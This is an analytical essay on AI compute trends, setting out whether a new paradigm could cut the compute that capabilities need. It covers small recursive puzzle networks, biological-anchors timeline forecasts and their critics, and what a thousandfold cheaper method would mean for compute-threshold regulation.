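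Recent systems use a trained network to guide the search instead. SOAR, which came second in the 2025 paper awards, fine-tunes a language model on records of its own searches and solves up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Its developers didn't have to write a special programming language for the puzzles, but a full count of SOAR's compute includes the language model's initial training.

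Yann LeCun, who built LeNet, wants to base AI on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Ilya Sutskever, who co-developed the 2014 translation network, has called for a return to research after years of scaling. Neither position implies that the next paradigm will need less compute. A world model that learns from video must process far more raw data than a language model trained on text, and research also requires compute for experiments.

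Investment in new approaches doesn't show whether the next paradigm will need far less compute, either. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on its puzzles by the end of 2024. Such a company might buy a large cluster to look for a method that, once found, needs little compute.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

In 2025, two small networks appeared to show that reasoning needs very little scale. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. HRM, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, learned from about 1,000 examples without pre-training on text.

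HRM repeatedly feeds its intermediate results back through the same small network. A fast part of the network updates these results several times, and then a slow part updates the plan. After each round, the network produces an answer and either stops or runs another round to improve it, up to a maximum of 16 rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues compare the two parts to brain regions that work at different speeds.

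*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed HRM's comparison with the brain and most of its complexity. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that alternates between revising its notes and revising its answer. TRM scored higher than HRM, and the paper won first place in the 2025 paper awards. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a later version that merges the notes and the answer into one set of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly.

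| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, developers' result | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, ARC Prize's hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' version of TRM | about 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | not published | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4, with thinking | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
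| System built on Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The small networks beat several language models from early 2025 but not the best ones of that year, and the gap has since widened. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes the leading scores on ARC-AGI-1 as near-human and cites a study in which the average crowd worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. The survey attributes the rise in scores to a shift from huge pre-training runs towards compute used while solving each puzzle. That shift doesn't necessarily reduce total compute.

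The results on ARC-AGI-2 are also too low to mean much. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, warn that scores below 5% probably reflect noise or lucky patterns. TRM's 7.8% is above that threshold, but it amounts to solving about nine of 120 puzzles. The newer version's lead of 0.5 points is equivalent to less than one puzzle.

### Where HRM's score came from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 puzzles its developers had never seen, which confirms that the method works. The drop from the developers' figure is on the large side of normal variation, but a network that had only memorised the public puzzles would have done far worse.

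HRM's hierarchy contributed little to its score. When the researchers replaced HRM's network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also uses more compute than that transformer, which could explain some of the gap. The repeated attempts to improve the answer mattered much more. Allowing a second attempt in training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled the score.

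The 1,000 training examples cited for HRM were 960 puzzles, and its developers made up to 1,000 variants of each by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. The 960 included the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, but not the answers HRM had to produce. In ARC Prize's tests, the model scored 41% when trained on the full set and still scored 31% when trained only on the worked examples from the test puzzles. Most of its performance therefore comes from training on worked examples from the puzzles it is tested on.

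HRM needs more training for every new set of puzzles, because it identifies each puzzle by a code it learns in training and can't determine which rule to apply without that code. For this reason, ARC Prize compares HRM with CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

### Few parameters, many operations

Parameter count is a poor guide to compute when a network reuses the same parameters many times. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) warn that a small recursive model needs more compute at inference than its size suggests, and that voting over many variants of each puzzle adds to that compute.

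A rough count for TRM shows the size of the effect. In each of 16 rounds it runs its network 21 times, or 336 times in all. The largest grids have 900 squares, and each parameter takes about two FLOP per square. TRM then repeats the whole process on 1,000 variants of the puzzle and picks the most common answer:

2 × 7 million × 900 × 336 × 1,000 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per puzzle.

A large language model that uses 10¹¹ FLOP per word could write about 42,000 words with that much compute.

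Training TRM takes far more compute. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on ARC for about three days on four H100 data-centre chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is about 60 times the estimate for training the large version of the original Transformer, which had many more parameters, and about 1/50,000 of GPT-4's training compute.

As with translation, whether TRM saves compute depends on whether we count the language model's training. Training TRM to solve only these 400 puzzles takes vastly less compute than building a language model from scratch. But TRM's training uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP per test puzzle, enough for an existing large language model to write 10 million words. A developer who retrained TRM for every new batch of 400 puzzles would match GPT-4's training compute after about 50,000 batches, or 20 million puzzles.

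The cost is also less striking than the parameter count. ARC Prize spent $148.50, or about $1.50 per puzzle, to train and run HRM on the 100 hidden puzzles. But Jolicoeur-Martineau could run her Sudoku experiments on a single chip in less than 36 hours, so researchers with small budgets can develop these methods.

### Is success on puzzles evidence about a paradigm?

Puzzles suit small networks unusually well because rotating a grid or swapping its colours gives a new, equally valid example. A developer can turn 1,000 puzzles into a million this way without collecting more data. There is no similar way to turn one medical case or legal contract into a thousand correct ones.

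Each puzzle family may also need its own network. The version of TRM that solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes in another test. A version with self-attention solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Both versions had to be trained separately on each task, whereas a language model attempts all of them with the same parameters, even if it fails.

Sudoku also shows that comparisons with language models can be misleading. Wang, Li and colleagues emphasize that leading language models solved none of the hard Sudokus, but an ordinary hand-written program can solve a Sudoku almost instantly, with no training. Beating a language model on Sudoku with little compute is therefore not evidence of a better paradigm, since the symbolic programs of the 1970s could do it too.

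These networks don't yet improve with size as language models do. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers in TRM and kept the amount of computation about the same, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks memorise the small training set, and says that the field still needs scaling laws for such models. But Glass and colleagues raised their Sudoku score from 91.2% to 96.7% by repeating the computation for 64 rounds at test time instead of 16. So extra compute still improves accuracy, even for a network with 5 million parameters.

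The useful idea in this work may be repeated refinement, which uses more operations instead of more parameters and needs few examples. It could make language models more efficient, or it could help only where a system can be trained on endless variants of the same problem. To find out, researchers would have to train recursive networks of several sizes on a broad mix of tasks and measure how much compute they need to match a language model on tasks neither was trained on.

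## What does the historical pattern imply for a cheaper future paradigm?

The history of AI gives good reason to expect developers to use more compute after the next paradigm change than before it, but much less reason to expect a particular capability to take more compute to produce. People often treat these as one prediction. The second matters more for forecasting when a capability will arrive, because a large fall in the compute it needs can bring it within reach of existing clusters.

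### The argument from past winners

The argument against a cheaper paradigm runs roughly like this:

1. Past winning methods used more compute than the methods they replaced.
2. The next winning method will resemble the past ones.
3. So the next winning method will need more compute.

Premise 1 is true of some changes and false of others. Neural language models used thousands of times as many operations as n-gram models to reach the same score, but Harpy and the transformer both used less compute than their closest rivals. If we count only changes between paradigms, the premise looks more plausible, but there are only two cases, the move from rules to statistics and the move from statistics to deep learning. The first is hard to judge because rule-based programs aren't trained, so they have no training compute to compare.

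Premise 2 is weaker. Speech recognition, translation and language modelling all moved to deep learning within about ten years, using the same kind of chips, similar networks and some of the same researchers, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this matters. If we start with no idea how often something happens, and it then happens in all n cases we observe, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Seven independent cases would give 89%, two would give 75%, and none would give 50%.

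Even those two cases come from a period when compute kept getting cheaper, so a method could use dozens of times as much compute as one from a decade earlier and be no harder to afford. People also remember the methods that grew enormous and forget many that stayed small, so success and heavy compute use look more closely linked than they were.

The earlier winners were also narrow. Mycin, Harpy and the phrase-based translators each did one job, while the General Problem Solver aimed at general ability and failed. No past case involved replacing a method that already handled almost any task involving text. A general successor couldn't save compute the way DENDRAL did, by relying on rules for one family of molecules, but the current system may waste more compute that a successor could avoid using.

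### Spending more and needing more

The word "need" in the conclusion can mean two things. If it means that developers will end up using more compute, the history supports the conclusion well. Compute at the frontier rose both after changes that saved compute, such as word2vec and the transformer, and after changes that didn't. It rose mainly because hardware got cheaper and large training runs brought better returns, and both trends would probably continue if a new paradigm replaced deep learning.

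If it means that a fixed capability will take more compute, the argument runs into a problem of logic. The compute that a capability requires is the amount used by the cheapest method anyone knows:

required compute = the smaller of (old method, new method)

A new method can lower the minimum compute needed for a given capability but can't raise it, because the old method still works. N-gram models didn't need more compute after LSTMs arrived. Researchers adopted methods that used more compute because those methods gave results the old ones couldn't reach in practice, or because they saved labour or data. New capabilities have therefore often taken more compute than old ones, but the compute needed for each may still have fallen.

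This reasoning doesn't apply to a capability that today's methods can never produce. No earlier compute figure sets an upper limit in that case, so the method that finally succeeds might need any amount. Much of the dispute among forecasters is about whether we are in that situation.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential attempt to forecast advanced AI from compute was Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra estimated how much compute 2020 methods would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains how she combined this estimate with forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency to predict when someone could afford the training run.

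Her main estimates start from a figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain. She multiplied it by ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. The training compute is then

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The number of examples grows with the size of the network, which she put at around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Her biggest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which she calls the effective horizon. A network predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a long project might need years of simulated experience before it is clear whether a change helped. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, so her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

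Cotra expected these requirements to fall as algorithms improved. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reproduces her reasoning. She distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, but her data concerned only steady improvement. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. On fixed hardware, the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra chose a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can't directly tune their methods for a system that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

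According to Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

A simplified version of the model shows what a cheaper paradigm would do to such a forecast. Let G be the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a capability requires R and the largest training run today uses C, the wait in years is

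ln(R/C) / ln G.

A new paradigm that needs a thousandth of the compute shortens the wait by ln(1,000) / ln G. The table assumes a starting gap of 10¹², the ratio of a 10³⁵ FLOP requirement to GPT-3's training compute. It uses two growth rates from "What Happened With Bio Anchors?", one that Cotra's model assumed and one that Epoch AI later estimated from real data.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait from 2020 | Time saved by a thousandfold cheaper method |
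|---|---|---|
| 3.6× (assumed in 2020) | about 22 years | about 5.4 years |
| 10.7× (later estimate) | about 12 years | about 2.9 years |

On these assumptions, even a saving as large as Byrnes expects would bring the date forward by only three to five years, provided the existing methods would have reached the same point anyway.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters can graph only the first.

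One of his examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that the best supercomputers would match it by then. He was nearly right about the supercomputers, which reached that speed in 2008. But in 1988 a typical AI program was like a chess program, which a person wrote and then ran. Moravec had no reason to expect a paradigm in which training takes millions or billions of times as much compute as a single use of the finished system.

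This is good evidence that an estimate made within one paradigm can fail in the next. But it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's other claim, that Cotra's figures were predictably too high. Moravec's estimate was too low, because he left out the training that the next paradigm needed. Yudkowsky grants that the move to deep learning raised compute a great deal. He thinks the next change is likelier to lower it, because deep learning has already removed much of the human knowledge that earlier methods required. With less of that knowledge left to replace by brute force, the next advance may reintroduce some of it.

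Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's rate of improvement on the past. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years, researchers in 2017 could have matched the 2019 language model GPT-2 without transformers by using about twice its compute. The methods of 2006 should also have produced a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He finds both implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on GPT-2, since LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as transformers even in small networks.

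The Go example raises a different difficulty, which is that older methods often had no way to use extra compute. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. According to Yudkowsky, its developers didn't train one big model instead because wider networks barely helped at the time and deeper ones didn't work. A steady halving rate can't describe a change from a method that stops improving to one that doesn't, because no finite amount of compute would have been enough for the old method.

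### Estimates as bounds

In the essay, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. If scaling up 2020 methods would eventually work, a better paradigm can only make the capability arrive sooner. This is the minimum rule again, and the best defence of estimates like Cotra's.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky recommends reading Cotra's report as a way to bound AI timelines, although he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions about how developers will build transformative AI that the report explicitly doesn't make. On this reading, Cotra estimated when training a brain-sized network for 10³⁵ FLOP would become affordable if nobody found anything better, without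 predicting that anyone would do it.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody knew the old method would work at any scale. He suspected that GPT-style networks would level off soon after GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. If so, there was no bound. He concedes to his imaginary opponent that it is hard to argue both that the estimate is too high because people will find something cheaper and that it is uninformative because the old method might fail. He ends up making two separate claims, that the estimation method is uninformative and that he expects AI sooner.

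An upper bound can also be too loose to be useful. One of Cotra's anchors was the total computation in the brains of all animals during evolution, which estimates put above 10⁴⁰ FLOP. One critic objected that the argument for the bound would be the same if the figure were 10⁶⁰. Defenders replied that the bound is worth explaining because many people treat such numbers as the minimum compute AI could require, when they are closer to the maximum.

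So far the evidence favours Cotra's view that existing methods would keep improving. Alexander writes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. The exact test Yudkowsky described hasn't happened, because developers also changed how they train these models and began letting them reason at length before answering. Some of his supporters think this is the kind of shift he had in mind. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count. It also took place within deep learning.

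Alexander blames the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly on her assumption about ordinary algorithmic progress. She assumed efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3. John Crox, reviewing Tom Davidson's later version of the model, found that using Epoch AI's numbers moved its median date from 2043 to 2030. Alexander's explanation doesn't require a change of paradigm.

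That distinction may not be clear-cut. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the threefold yearly improvement is the delayed effect of one invention from 2017. A forecaster who extends the trend is then assuming that researchers will keep making inventions with effects that large.

### Alexander on the next paradigm

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) addresses people who think large language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) and conclude that it must be far away. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, then asks how long it would take to arrive.

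His estimate uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will last about T more. In the version that fits his figures, the chance that it lasts more than t further years is T/(T + t). He dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen years ago.

| Size of the advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
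| Like the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Like deep learning | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the first column because its three to five years is about as long as many people expect AGI to take with language models alone. By the same formula, there is a one-in-four chance of waiting longer than the 27 or 48 years in the last column. He thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI may soon speed up their work.

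The result depends heavily on which advances count. Alexander's list includes the reasoning methods of 2024, and starting from those would give a median wait of two years. Counting only changes as large as the shift from hand-written rules to statistics, which began in the late 1980s, would give a median wait of nearly forty years. The formula can't show how large an advance AGI requires.

His second argument is that a new method could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the clusters, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. This seems right if the method runs well on existing chips, but the clusters would help much less if it needs different ones.

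Alexander also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the ideas they already have, and then a return to scaling from where it left off. Readers questioned several parts of this argument. One said that companies racing towards AGI are probably exploring every approach already. Another thought that continual learning, the ability to keep learning while at work, has to be designed into a system from the start, so developers couldn't add it to a finished language model. A third saw little reason for developers to try this yet, because they replace their models every few months.

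The prediction that progress will resume at the old level and rate holds only if the new method is about as compute-efficient as language models when it takes over. If it needed far less compute, progress would jump above the old level.

### A thousandfold saving meets a large cluster

Suppose the largest training runs take 10²⁷ FLOP, last 90 days and cost $1 billion. A laboratory then discovers a method that achieves the same results with a thousandth of the compute at every scale and runs well on the laboratory's existing chips. Suppose also that a law imposes safety duties on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

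| | Old method | New method, same capability | New method, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Compute the old method would need to match it | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Time on the whole cluster | 90 days | about 2 hours | 90 days |
| Cost | $1 billion | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Covered by the law | Yes | No | Yes |

The laboratory could reproduce its best model in an afternoon and have a much better one within three months. If error fell with compute as it does for modern transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a thousandfold increase would cut the avoidable error by nearly half. At 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute, an increase that large would otherwise take about three years. With the compute needed for one full run, researchers could also test a thousand versions at the level of the old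 frontier, which would help them fix the problems that any new method has.

The jump could also be much smaller. The new method might level off just above the old frontier, like a model with a false assumption built in, and then the only benefit would be using less compute. Or the saving might shrink and disappear as networks grow, as the curves for built-in symmetry suggested. A test at 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't reveal either problem, so the laboratory would have to risk a larger run.

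Spending would hardly change at first. Owners have already paid for their chips, so they would keep running them as long as the work brought in more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Orders for new chips could then rise or fall. Under the spending model described earlier, the best long-run budget ranges from a thousandth of the old one, if customers want only the old capability, to a thousand times the old one, if value grows with the square root of compute. If demand for chips fell, they would become cheaper to rent, and more developers could enter the field.

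The law would still cover the most capable models, as long as the leading laboratories used their full budgets. It would miss developers who matched the old frontier models for $1 million, even though their models would have the capabilities that had worried lawmakers. Rules that track large clusters would have the same weakness, because a developer that once needed 100,000 chips for 90 days could do the same job in the same time with 100 chips.

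Ordinary progress also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. Lawmakers have time to adjust to that, but they would have almost none after a sudden change of paradigm. They could lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, but the law would then also cover models built with the old method that are no more capable than GPT-3. To avoid that, the law would have to set a separate threshold for each method or rely on tests of what models can do, and regulators would first need to find out which small developers had models worth testing.
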